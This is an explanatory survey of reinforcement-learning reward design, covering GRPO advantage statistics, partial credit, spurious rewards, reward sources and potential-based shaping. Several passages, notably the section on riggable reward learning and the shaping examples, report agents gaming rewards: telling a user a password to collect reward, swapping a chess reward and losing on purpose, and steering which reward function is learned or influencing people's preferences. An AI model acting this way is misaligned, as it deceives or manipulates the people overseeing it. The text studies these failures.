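GRPO only compares the answers in a group with each other. If they are all wrong, they have the same reward and an advantage of 0, so the group does not change the model. This is similar to an agent that has never reached its goal. The model also doesn't change if all the answers are correct, whereas a Q-learning agent that keeps earning a reward will keep raising its estimate until it is accurate.

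If the success rate is p, the chance that a group of G answers all get the same score is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a group of eight, this chance is less than 1% when the success rate is 50%. It rises to 43% when the success rate is 10% or 90%, and to 92% when it is 1%.

Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that the model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each.

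| Answers per group | Share of groups with no effect |
|---|---|
| 4 | 59% |
| 8 | 44% |
| 16 | 32% |
| 32 | 23% |
| 64 | 17% |

Larger groups of answers help, but with diminishing returns. Llama had failed every attempt at 4% of the problems and solved another 7% on every attempt. For these problems, sampling more would rarely produce a group with both correct and incorrect answers.

Models can succeed much less often on long tasks. *Tev* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, in a simulated warehouse, where it could make up to 60 tool calls before submitting its work. The original model and a trained version each made eight attempts at each of 12 variants of the task. None of the 192 attempts earned the reward for completing the task, so none of the 24 groups of eight attempts would have had any effect on training.

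### Does dividing by the standard deviation distort training?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO gives too much weight to very easy and very hard problems. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the group's average reward from each reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.

Without division by the standard deviation, σ, the size of the update is proportional to σ² instead of σ. A problem with a 10% success rate then has 36% as much influence as one with a 50% success rate, compared with 60% under ordinary GRPO. Under ordinary GRPO, an even split between successes and failures still produces a larger update than a lopsided one. With eight answers, σ is 0.5 for an even split and 0.33 for a 7–1 split. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes GRPO's formula as giving the most emphasis to problems whose outcome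 is almost decided, which is true of the advantages of individual answers but not of the group's total effect.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards also changes what the training maximises. Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, maximises the average success rate, so a one-point improvement counts equally on every problem. With large groups, GRPO instead maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the success rate on a problem. A small improvement then counts for 1/√(p(1 − p)) times its size, a factor of 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%.

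Bay and Yearick calculate that dividing by the standard deviation raises the share of the total update on Big-Math that comes from problems with success rates below 10% or above 90%. With very large groups, the share rises from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, it rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because so many groups for these problems have no effect on the update.

Extra weight on hard problems may be useful. In the same simulation, the hardest quarter of the problems reached an average success rate of 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. However, the simulated model had a separate parameter for each problem, so learning to solve one could not help with another. Dividing by σ, which is never above 0.5, also at least doubles every update, so some of the difference may come from larger steps. According to *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), the division also makes updates less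 noisy and training more stable.

Dr. GRPO also corrects a bias in how GRPO treats long answers. GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so if two wrong answers have the same advantage and one is ten times as long, each token in the longer answer gets a tenth of the penalty. This favours long wrong answers and short correct ones. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with each method and found that Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter while maintaining accuracy. They suggest that this bias partly explains why answers grew steadily longer in earlier training runs, which researchers had often taken as a sign of better reasoning. Because Dr. GRPO removes both this division and the one that affects the weighting of easy and hard problems, the experiment doesn't show how much that weighting matters by itself.

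### Filtering and ordering problems

A method called DAPO avoids wasting updates by discarding every group of answers that is all correct or all wrong and generating more until it has enough mixed groups. This can require many extra answers. With eight answers per group, a problem with a 1% success rate produces about one mixed group in 13, so getting one takes about 104 answers. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, DAPO learned fastest per update but had to generate 3.5 times as many answers.

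Filtering cannot help with a problem that the model never solves. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, used DAPO to train models on logic puzzles and often found very few mixed groups in a batch. Early in training, they sometimes found none, even after a second attempt, and had to use a batch with no useful comparisons.

A language model can learn from a task even if its initial success rate is low. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a single puzzle that it initially solved in 5 of 16 attempts, and separately on one that it solved in 1 of 16. In both cases, it reached high accuracy on the puzzle within a few dozen updates. It also got better at other puzzles of the same type, but not at puzzles of other types.

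Designers can also arrange problems in a curriculum, so that the model has some successes at each stage. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) trains models first on mathematics, using DAPO's filter, and then on other kinds of reasoning. Easy problems may be enough if the model already has the relevant skills. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on grade-school mathematics and nearly doubled its accuracy on much harder tests. But when they used a prompt format that suited the model poorly, training on a narrow set of problems gave worse results than training on a broad one.

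### Rewards for each step or turn

Giving partial credit is another way to get useful comparisons from hard problems. *SpeechGym* (2026) does this for voice agents by adding 0.1 for each successful tool call and subtracting 0.1 for each failed one. Four failed attempts that would all have earned 0 might then earn 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. If these totals were the rewards in GRPO's formula, the advantages would be about 1.18, −1.52, 0.51 and −0.17.

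When every attempt in a group fails, small partial rewards still produce advantages as large as those in a group with real successes. Making the partial rewards a hundred times smaller would not change the advantages, because they are divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would shrink by the same factor. *Tev* notes that its partial reward becomes the entire objective in such groups, and considers this safe only because the reward measures exact progress towards the correct final state. A less accurate reward could teach the model to collect partial credit without finishing the task.

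Rewards for individual steps can also improve mathematical reasoning. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) rewards each step according to how it changes the model's own confidence, and compares this method with ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math models. The step-level method had the highest average accuracy, with gains of 27.7 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 31.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. Average answer length fell by about a third.

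More information about individual steps doesn't always help. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, tested this in a simulated shop where a customer service agent has to find a customer's order, look up products and then change the database. A program checks only the database. They collected one set of attempts from Qwen3-14B, used it to make a single update under each reward scheme, and repeated the process with five random seeds. The scores, from 0 to 1, come from checks on new attempts.

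| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 |
| 1 for success, 0 otherwise | 0.484 |
| Partial credit, same advantage for every turn | 0.563 |
| The same, with only three reward levels | 0.560 |
| Partial credit, focused on turns that changed the database correctly | 0.510 |
| Partial credit, focused on random turns (four seeds) | 0.513 |

Partial credit for the whole attempt worked better than a reward for success alone, and three levels of reward were almost as good as a finer scale. This suggests that most of the benefit came simply from telling failed attempts apart. But focusing the credit on turns where the database improved worked no better than focusing it on random turns.

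Zhou and colleagues explain this by noting that a task typically takes five to eight tool calls, but in 98% of attempts all the measurable progress came from one turn, the final change to the database. The earlier lookups got no credit, although the agent could not have made the change without them. RUDDER, which moves reward to the steps that caused it, avoids this problem when its predictions are good, because a useful lookup raises the predicted reward. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, concentrating credit on particular steps worked better than spreading it evenly only when the checker could judge more than about 80% of the necessary steps.

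Rewarding success alone made the model worse with four of the five seeds, but this is weak evidence about full training runs. Zhou and colleagues studied only the first update, because the different versions would have collected different data afterwards. Their limit on update size also made all the updates equally large, so a reward that distinguished fewer attempts did not lead to a smaller change. The evidence that focused credit does harm is broader, since the harm also appeared in Qwen3-8B and, over 32 seeds, in an agent based on Llama 3.1.

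### Three rewards for a small search agent

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (September 2026), Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues compared three rewards in longer training runs. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with 0.8 billion parameters, to search Wikipedia for answers to questions that each required several connected facts. The model attempted each question five times.

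With the first reward, an answer earned 1 if it matched a reference answer exactly and 0 otherwise. The second gave partial credit for shared words. For example, "Curie" would earn 0.67 if the reference answer were "Marie Curie". The third also gave 0.1 to answers that shared no words with the reference but had the right format.

Each version was trained with three random seeds, which changed the order of the questions and the model's random choices. The table shows the average percentage of exact matches on seven sets of questions for the best checkpoint from the first 180 updates. The untrained model scored 9.2%.

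| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1% | 26.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% |
| Shared words | 31.3% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 30.5% |
| Shared words and format | 32.2% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 30.7% |

The exact-match reward did worst with every seed, even though the test measured exact matches. If the reward made no difference, there would be a 1 in 27 chance of the exact-match reward coming last with all three seeds, and a 1 in 9 chance of some reward doing so. The shared-words reward beat the exact-match reward by 1.2 points with one seed and 6.9 with another. Neither partial-credit reward was consistently better than the other.

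The order of the rewards changed with longer training, though only the runs with seed 44 continued for about 310 updates. In those runs, the exact-match reward reached 31.8%, slightly ahead of the version with credit for format (30.9%) but behind shared words alone (35.2%). Part of the exact-match reward's earlier disadvantage may therefore be that models learn more slowly from it. Jayadas and colleagues also chose the best version of each model using the same questions they reported results on, which inflates all the scores and could affect some rewards more than others.

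They suspect that the exact-match reward left too many groups with identical scores. Early in training, only about 4.6% of attempts were exact matches. If every question had been equally hard, about 79% of groups of five would have contained no match, and the true share was probably higher because some questions are harder than others. But they did not record how often groups had identical scores, so the explanation remains untested.

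Much of the difference on questions that needed several searches came from attempts that never finished. The model failed to finish 22.8% of its attempts at these questions when trained with a reward for exact matches, 12.7% with a reward for shared words, and 5.0% with a reward for shared words and format. Among finished attempts with two searches, the exact-match version was the most accurate. These results fit the exact-match reward, which gives 0 for both a wrong answer and no answer.

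Partial credit is not always better in this kind of task. Jayadas and colleagues cite one study of a larger model in which a reward for shared words worked better than a reward for exact matches, and another in which it worked worse because the model stopped giving final answers.

### Learning only from successes or only from failures

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on either only its correct answers, with a reward of +1, or only its wrong ones, with a reward of −1. They tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems, and AIME, a harder competition. They measured how often the model solved a problem in one try, and how often at least one of 256 tries was correct.

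| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Failures, plus successes at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training on failures alone worked nearly as well as GRPO when the model had one try at each problem, and better when it had 256. Training on successes alone made the model more accurate on its first try, but it solved fewer problems when given many tries. The differences on AIME at 256 tries are small in terms of problems solved, because each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 percentage points.

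A model can learn from failures alone. Suppose it has three ways to begin an answer. A is wrong and has a probability of 60%, while B and C are both right and have probabilities of 30% and 10%. With the simple policy gradient update and a step size of 1, penalising A lowers its probability to about 44% and raises B to about 44% and C to about 12%. If the model instead chooses B and gets a reward, B rises to about 59%, while A falls to about 32% and C to about 9%, even though C is also right.

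This difference depends on which answers the model happens to produce. Averaged over all its possible choices, the two methods would push the model in exactly the same direction in this example, because rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure differ from rewards of 0 and −1 only by a constant. Like a baseline, that constant does not change the average update. Successes-only training therefore probably reduces variety because the model learns repeatedly from a limited sample of correct answers, which favours whichever ones appeared first.

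Later experiments were less favourable to training on failures alone. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested three models, all from the Qwen family or based on it. Training only on successes or only on failures improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but less than training on both, and either method damaged the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess answers without working them out when it trained only on successes, and eventually produced garbled text when it trained only on failures. Zhu and colleagues had also found that performance fell after hundreds of updates on failures alone, but not when they included successes at a low weight.

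Wu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500, a sample of MATH problems, and on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles that neither model could solve well at the start.

| Training | Qwen, MATH-500 | Llama, MATH-500 | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 32.5% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Successes and failures | 71.0% | 38.6% | 42.6% | 21.0% |
| Successes only | 70.3% | 35.7% | 24.8% | 13.0% |
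| Failures only | 68.7% | 36.9% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

Training on failures alone was enough for both models in mathematics but did not help either with the logic puzzles. This makes sense if penalizing an answer shifts probability towards other answers that were already likely. When those include good answers, the model improves, but when almost all of them are wrong, it replaces one mistake with another. In the second case, a few successes are much more informative than many failures.

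### Why can random rewards improve a model?

In some experiments, models have improved even with "spurious" rewards, which are unrelated to whether their answers are correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The same approach did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

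A reward assigned by coin toss produces large updates because a 50% success rate gives the rewards their largest possible standard deviation. But it is as likely to reward a bad answer as a good one, so the updates should cancel out on average. The consistent direction of training must therefore come from something other than the reward.

One possible explanation is clipping, which GRPO inherits from PPO. Clipping stops an update from raising or lowering a token's probability further once that probability has changed by a set proportion, often 20%. A probability of 90% cannot rise by 20%, so clipping can only limit how far it falls. Over many random updates, this could make the model's most likely habits even more likely. One of Qwen2.5-Math's habits is to reason by writing code, which often helps it solve mathematics problems.

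*Checking the Checkers* also describes research arguing that this effect is too small to explain the improvement, and reporting gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are, and doesn't help the model learn anything from the rewards.

Another possibility is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer test that could not have been in the model's training data, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

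The prompt may matter as well. Liu and colleagues found that, before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0% of MATH-500 when given only the question, but 50.6% with Qwen's usual prompt format. This 18.4-point difference is nearly as large as the improvement from random rewards. Some of the improvement from training could therefore be recovery from an unsuitable prompt rather than new ability.

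Wu and colleagues tested random rewards on mathematics and on a set of puzzles called Operation, which both models could often solve given enough tries. Neither model could complete the text of the Operation puzzles from their opening words, so there was no sign that either had memorised them. The researchers also tried rewarding only wrong answers, and rewarding any answer in the right format.

| Reward | Qwen, MATH-500 | Llama, MATH-500 | Qwen, Operation | Llama, Operation |
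|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.8% | 32.5% | 27.2% | 60.4% |
| Correct answers | 71.0% | 38.6% | 82.4% | 76.0% |
| Random | 57.5% | 26.8% | 53.6% | 69.2% |
| Wrong answers | 57.0% | 26.4% | 60.8% | 70.0% |
| Right format | 55.3% | 31.5% | 37.2% | 68.8% |

All three spurious rewards improved both models on Operation, so the effect is not unique to Qwen and does not require memorised answers. Wu and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on whether the model already has the necessary skills. This fits most of their results, but on another set of puzzles they placed in the same category, rewarding wrong answers made both models slightly worse. Correct rewards beat all the spurious ones for both models on both tasks in the table.

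*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested how much the starting model and the prompt matter. It trained OLMo-2 with random rewards on meaningless sequences of tokens, presented either alone or after an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The two setups led to very different accuracy, although neither the token sequences nor the rewards contained any mathematics. The same happened with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In another comparison, two versions of OLMo-2 trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other.

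## Does it matter whether reward comes from a program, a person or the agent itself?

The source of a reward has no direct effect on the values an agent learns. The Q-learning update uses reward only as a number, r, so an agent would learn the same values from a person as from a program if both always gave the same numbers in the same situations. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe rewards as abstract signals "whose source and meaning are irrelevant" to the learning algorithms.

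An agent can learn different values for situations it can tell apart. For example, if only a person gives reward, and a robot can see whether that person is in the room, it can learn one set of values for when the person is there and another for when it is alone. The reward numbers also tend to differ by source, because programs, people and agents produce reward in different ways.

### How real sources differ

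A programmed reward often depends only on the agent's state and action, while a person may also consider what happened earlier. Someone watching the corridor might reward a move right from square 2 if the agent has come straight from square 1, but not if it has been pacing back and forth. An agent whose state is just its current square learns the average of the two rewards.

People's standards also change. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) therefore suggests giving more weight to a trainer's recent rewards. For example, a trainer might give 1 for an action 100 times, then start to expect something better and give 0. An agent that averages all its rewards needs another 900 tries before its estimate falls to 0.1, while an agent with a constant step size of 0.1 needs about 22.

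Some rewards depend on what the agent has already learned or done. To encourage exploration, an agent can give itself a reward of 1/n for its nth visit to a square, so the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.01. People also base rewards on past performance when they praise improvement.

Rewards from people often arrive late. If an agent makes ten decisions per second and a person takes half a second to press a button, the agent has taken about five more actions by then. Knox and Stone's method for fast tasks therefore shares each reward among several recent actions. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews attempts to read reward from a person's brain activity instead. The brain's response to seeing a mistake typically peaks within half a second, and the person doesn't have to press anything.

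A person may also press no button, because they disapprove, have no opinion or have looked away. If the agent treats this as a reward of 0, it will learn that a mistake nobody noticed was better than one that earned −1.

Finally, an agent may be able to influence its reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) mentions an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password and benefits when the user enters it correctly. The algorithm can earn more reward by telling the user the password.

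The table compares typical cases. It includes reward models, which are networks that learn to predict human judgements and then supply reward in people's place.

| Source | What the reward depends on | Late or missing? | How an agent could influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Usually state and action, by a fixed rule | Sometimes late, rarely missing | Interfering with what the program measures |
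| Person watching | Also earlier events, the person's mood and the agent's skill | Slightly late, often missing | Influencing the person |
| Reward model | The behaviour it scores, by a rule that stays fixed until retraining | Often only at the end, rarely missing | Finding behaviour that it scores too highly |
| Agent itself | What the agent has already learned or done | Usually neither | Changing its own knowledge or confidence |

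### Reward from inside the agent

Barto (2012) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that all of an animal's reward signals come from inside it. Food and praise are outside the body, but the brain produces the signal that drives learning. He compares a reinforcement learning agent to the part of an animal that learns from reward, not to the whole animal. The learning part doesn't have complete control over the part that produces reward, even though both are inside the animal.

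Psychologists call motivation extrinsic when people do something for a separate outcome, such as a prize, and intrinsic when they do it because it is interesting or enjoyable. The brain produces the reward signal in both cases, so the signal's source doesn't distinguish them. Barto instead describes a continuum in how directly behaviors contribute to survival and reproduction. Eating contributes fairly directly, while play and exploration contribute through a longer and less certain chain of events.

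Intrinsic reward is also different from learned value, such as the value that square 2 of the corridor acquires because it leads to the goal. Singh and colleagues review evidence against an influential theory that animals explore only because exploring has led to things like food in the past. Hungry rats sometimes explore unfamiliar places instead of eating, and children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn what exploring leads to. Exploration also remains rewarding when it is no longer paired with food, whereas learned associations fade.

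What an animal finds interesting can change as it learns. Barto describes a 1957 experiment in which rats ran around a figure-eight track with horizontal stripes on the walls of one loop and vertical stripes on the other. Vertical stripes give a running rat a more varied view. Rats that first preferred the horizontal stripes later spent most of their time with the vertical ones, but rats rarely switched the other way. The researchers proposed that familiar patterns become boring and slightly more complex ones become attractive.

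Language models can generate their own reward too. *No Free Lunch* (2025) explains that many methods reward a model for confidence, measured by how far it concentrates its probability on a few options. Another method rewards answers that agree with the majority of the model's answers to the same problem. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) used a confidence score as the only reward in GRPO. The model did as well on mathematics benchmarks as one trained on correct answers, and better on other tasks such as writing code.

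Rewarding a model for its confident or popular answers can work while those answers are more likely to be right. But suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem and six of them give the same wrong number. With majority voting, GRPO gives those six an advantage of +0.58 and the other two −1.73, as it would if the six were correct, so training makes the mistake more common.

*Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which rewards for confidence first improved reasoning about as much as rewards for correct answers, then made it worse than before training. Lu, Yang and colleagues also report in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) that models can become more confident and less accurate as this training continues. Their method compares answers in several ways and gives a positive reward only when enough of the comparisons agree.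 It preserved accuracy better during long training.

### When the designer's objective is not the best reward

Singh and colleagues tested whether an agent should learn from its designer's objective. They scored simulated agents by how much food the agents ate, but let them learn from other rewards and searched for the reward that led to the highest score.

In one experiment, a simulated bird searched for worms in three dead-end corridors. There was always one worm at the end of one of the corridors, and the bird could see it only when it was on the same square. After the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird learned from experience where its actions led and used this knowledge to plan, but it couldn't remember which corridors it had already checked. The table shows averages over 200 lives of 10,000 steps each.

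| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| 1 for eating | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moved at random | 60.5 |
| A little for eating, more for actions not taken recently | 408.7 |

When the bird was rewarded only for eating, it usually found one worm and then kept going back to the same corridor, because it expected food where it had found food before. But no worm could appear there until the bird had eaten one somewhere else.

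The best reward was 0.147 for eating plus 0.989 × (1 − 1/c), where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. Repeating an action after 2 steps earned about 0.49, and repeating it after 20 steps earned about 0.94, so the bird kept searching the corridors systematically. The reward for eating was still necessary, because without it the bird would rarely have eaten the worms it found.

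In the other experiment, a Q-learning agent had all the information it needed but little time to learn. Two boxes stood in the corners of a grid, and the agent had to open one and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward schemes. The best scheme based only on eating gave 0.5 after a meal and −0.01 on every other step. The best scheme overall gave 0.3 or 0.5 after a meal, −0.01 when a box had just been opened and −0.05 on other steps.

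This made opening even an empty box better than doing something else, so the agent already knew how to reach and open the boxes when food appeared. It also learned to run back and forth between them. An agent rewarded only for eating mostly stayed beside one box, waiting for it to close so that it could open it again.

In both experiments, the best reward compensated for a limitation of the agent. With enough time, a stable environment and a learning method guaranteed to find the best policy, rewarding only eating would have been enough. Singh and colleagues suggest that evolution made play and exploration rewarding for similar reasons, even though they only indirectly help animals leave descendants.

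The search included the designer's objective as a candidate, so the best reward was almost bound to do at least as well as that objective. The size of the improvement and the kinds of behaviour that the best rewards encouraged are more informative. These rewards were also specific to the agents. For example, a bird that could remember where it had looked would have less need for a reward that kept it moving.

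### Combining a person's reward with a program's

A program and a person can provide different information about the same task. In chess, a program can give +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but these rewards come too late to show which moves mattered. A person can judge each move immediately but will sometimes be wrong. Knox and Stone describe human reward as rich in information but flawed, and programmed reward as poor in information but flawless because it defines the task.

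Their earlier method, TAMER, learns only from a person who watches the agent and gives positive or negative rewards, for example by pressing buttons. The agent learns a function H(s,a) that predicts these rewards and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. It doesn't add up future rewards, on the assumption that the person has already considered the long-term consequences. H is therefore more like an action value than a reward. TAMER agents learned faster at first than agents with programmed reward, but many of the agents with programmed reward eventually performed better.

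Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, compared four ways of using H, a learned model of a human trainer's reward, to help an agent that also learns action values from programmed reward. The parameter β controls how much H influences the agent.

| Method | How the agent uses H |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds βH(s,a) to each reward |
| Q augmentation | Adds βH(s,a) to action values when choosing actions and when learning |
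| Action biasing | Adds βH(s,a) to action values only when choosing actions |
| Control sharing | Takes the action with the highest H with probability β |

They tested these methods on two tasks. In mountain car, the agent gets −1 per step until it drives up a hill, and in cart pole it gets +1 for each step that it keeps a pole balanced. Action biasing and control sharing worked best on both tasks. Agents using either method earned more than agents that learned from only one source of reward, both over the whole run and at the end. Reward shaping helped in mountain car but made no significant difference in cart pole.

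If H changes only the agent's choices, the agent's values can remain accurate predictions of the programmed reward. Suppose a trainer mistakenly favors left in square 2 of the corridor, where moving right is better by 0.171, so that H is −1 for right and +1 for left. If β starts at 1 and falls by 2% per episode, H can outweigh accurate action values for about 122 episodes, after which the agent goes right. If the agent added H to its rewards instead, the mistake would also enter its values, and the agent would have to unlearn it.

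The starting estimates affect how useful the trainer's advice is. In their earlier study, Knox and Stone found that most combinations worked better with pessimistic estimates than with optimistic ones. Optimistic estimates encourage an agent to move on from actions it has tried, which here are the ones the trainer favours.

That study also tested a method that used H only to compare states, not actions, and found that it had little effect. This suggests that the trainers' rewards contained information about which action was better in a given state, but little about which states were better. The trainers may also have adapted to TAMER, which doesn't use information about states.

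In these tests, the trainer finished before the agent began learning from programmed reward. Knox and Stone's 2012 paper also introduced a version that lets a person step in at any time. The person's influence grows in situations where they have recently given rewards and fades elsewhere. Agents with this help did better than agents without it on both tasks, and in cart pole even the least successful combination earned almost twice as much. But each condition had only three runs, and one of the researchers was the trainer.

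*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a larger and more recent study with 50 participants, turned people's continuous feedback into frequent rewards. It also trained a second model to imitate the feedback so that learning could continue after the person stopped. Ten minutes of feedback raised the agents' success rate by up to 30% compared with the same algorithm without it. A person's feedback can therefore work well as reward, despite the weak results for reward shaping in cart pole.

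### When an agent can influence which reward it learns

An agent that is still learning its reward function, the rule that assigns rewards to outcomes, may be able to influence what it learns. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The answer determines which reward function is correct. The return is 10 if the answer is banker and 1 if it is doctor, because banking is easier.

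If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother gives the higher return. The child learns nothing by asking her and is only choosing the easier goal. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change the average reward function it expects to end up with, and unriggable if they can't.

A stricter condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, which means that the correct reward function depends only on facts about the world, and the agent's actions can only reveal them. In symbols,

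P(R|h) = Σ P(R|μ) P(μ|h)

where R is a reward function, h is everything the agent has done and observed, and the sum is over the possible worlds μ. The agent's experience changes how likely it thinks each world is, but not which reward function is correct in that world. If the parents always agree, for example, asking either one only reveals what both think.

Now suppose that each parent's answer is an independent coin toss. The process is unriggable, because asking either parent gives a 50% chance of each answer. But the child can still influence it, since the child's choice of parent determines the outcome when the parents disagree.

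Riggable learning can make an agent choose an action that is worse than another under every reward function. If asking the mother lowers the return by 1 under both reward functions, the child still asks her, for a return of 9 instead of 1. Asking the father would give a higher return under either function, 10 instead of 9 for a banker and 1 instead of 0 for a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with the best policy for an unriggable process never makes such a choice.

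The level of reward also affects whom the child asks. Adding 10 to every return under the doctor function would not change what a future doctor should do, but it would raise the return from asking the father to 11, so the child would ask him instead.

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas with Q-learning on a small grid, where the agent could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, and the father was closer to the agent than the mother was. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared the ordinary agent with one whose reward function always matched the answer she would give.

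| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent did | Return it expected | Return by the mother's answer | Return of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asked the mother, took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asked nobody, took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | Asked the father, followed his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking, because until it heard an answer it gave each reward function a weight of one half, so the money counted for 5. When only the mother would say "banker", it made an unnecessary trip to ask her, because the money counted for the full 10 only after she answered.

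An agent can do even worse without rigging the average. In another example, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it earns 1 if its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is still 50%, but losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program swaps the rewards and then loses.

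Contact with an AI system can also change people's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning to allow the same event to earn different rewards as a person's preferences change. It argues that existing training methods may encourage AI systems to influence people in questionable ways.

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to base the reward on what would have happened without the agent's influence. Suppose someone will write the reward function on a piece of paper in an hour. An agent that has to follow what is on the paper could write its own reward function there. If the agent instead had to follow what the person would have written had nobody switched it on, writing on the paper would not change its goal. With this remedy, people would have to specify much more in advance, since any process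 that they can modify while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable.

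## Why do rewards for partial progress go wrong, and when are they safe?

A shaping reward is extra reward that a designer adds to guide learning, usually for partial progress. It can go wrong when an agent can collect it again and again without finishing the task. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned reward for riding towards the goal but lost nothing for riding away from it. It learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

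If the goal is far away, the cyclist moves closer to it for half of each circle and farther away for the other half. A lap with a radius of 20 metres therefore includes about 40 metres of rewarded progress, even though the cyclist ends where it started.

In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) shows the arithmetic with a row of four squares and a goal at the right end. Each step earns −1, and entering the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step to the right. A step right now earns 2 and a step left still earns −1, so going back one square and forward again earns 1 in total. Without discounting, an agent can always earn more by delaying entry to the goal.

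With discounting, whether the agent finishes depends on the discount factor γ. For an agent next to the goal, going back and forth forever has a return of (2γ − 1)/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.99 this is about 49, so the agent prefers the reward of 100 for finishing. At γ = 0.999 it is about 499, and the agent never finishes. The behavior changes at about γ = 0.995, so a bonus that was harmless in one training run can keep the agent from finishing in the next if someone raises γ.

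A penalty of 3 for every step to the left would solve the problem here. Going back and forward again would then give a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added any bonuses.

### A bonus that the agent has to pay back

The slides explain a paper of the same name, in which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. Each move from s to s′ then earns the usual reward plus

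F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Each step adds γ times the potential of the state the agent enters to its reward and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. For example, suppose an agent can loop through three states, A, B and C, with potentials of 0, 10 and 20, and γ = 0.9.

| Move | Bonus | Discounted bonus, starting from A |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 | 7.2 |
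| C to A | 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20 | −16.2 |
| Whole lap | −3 | 0 |

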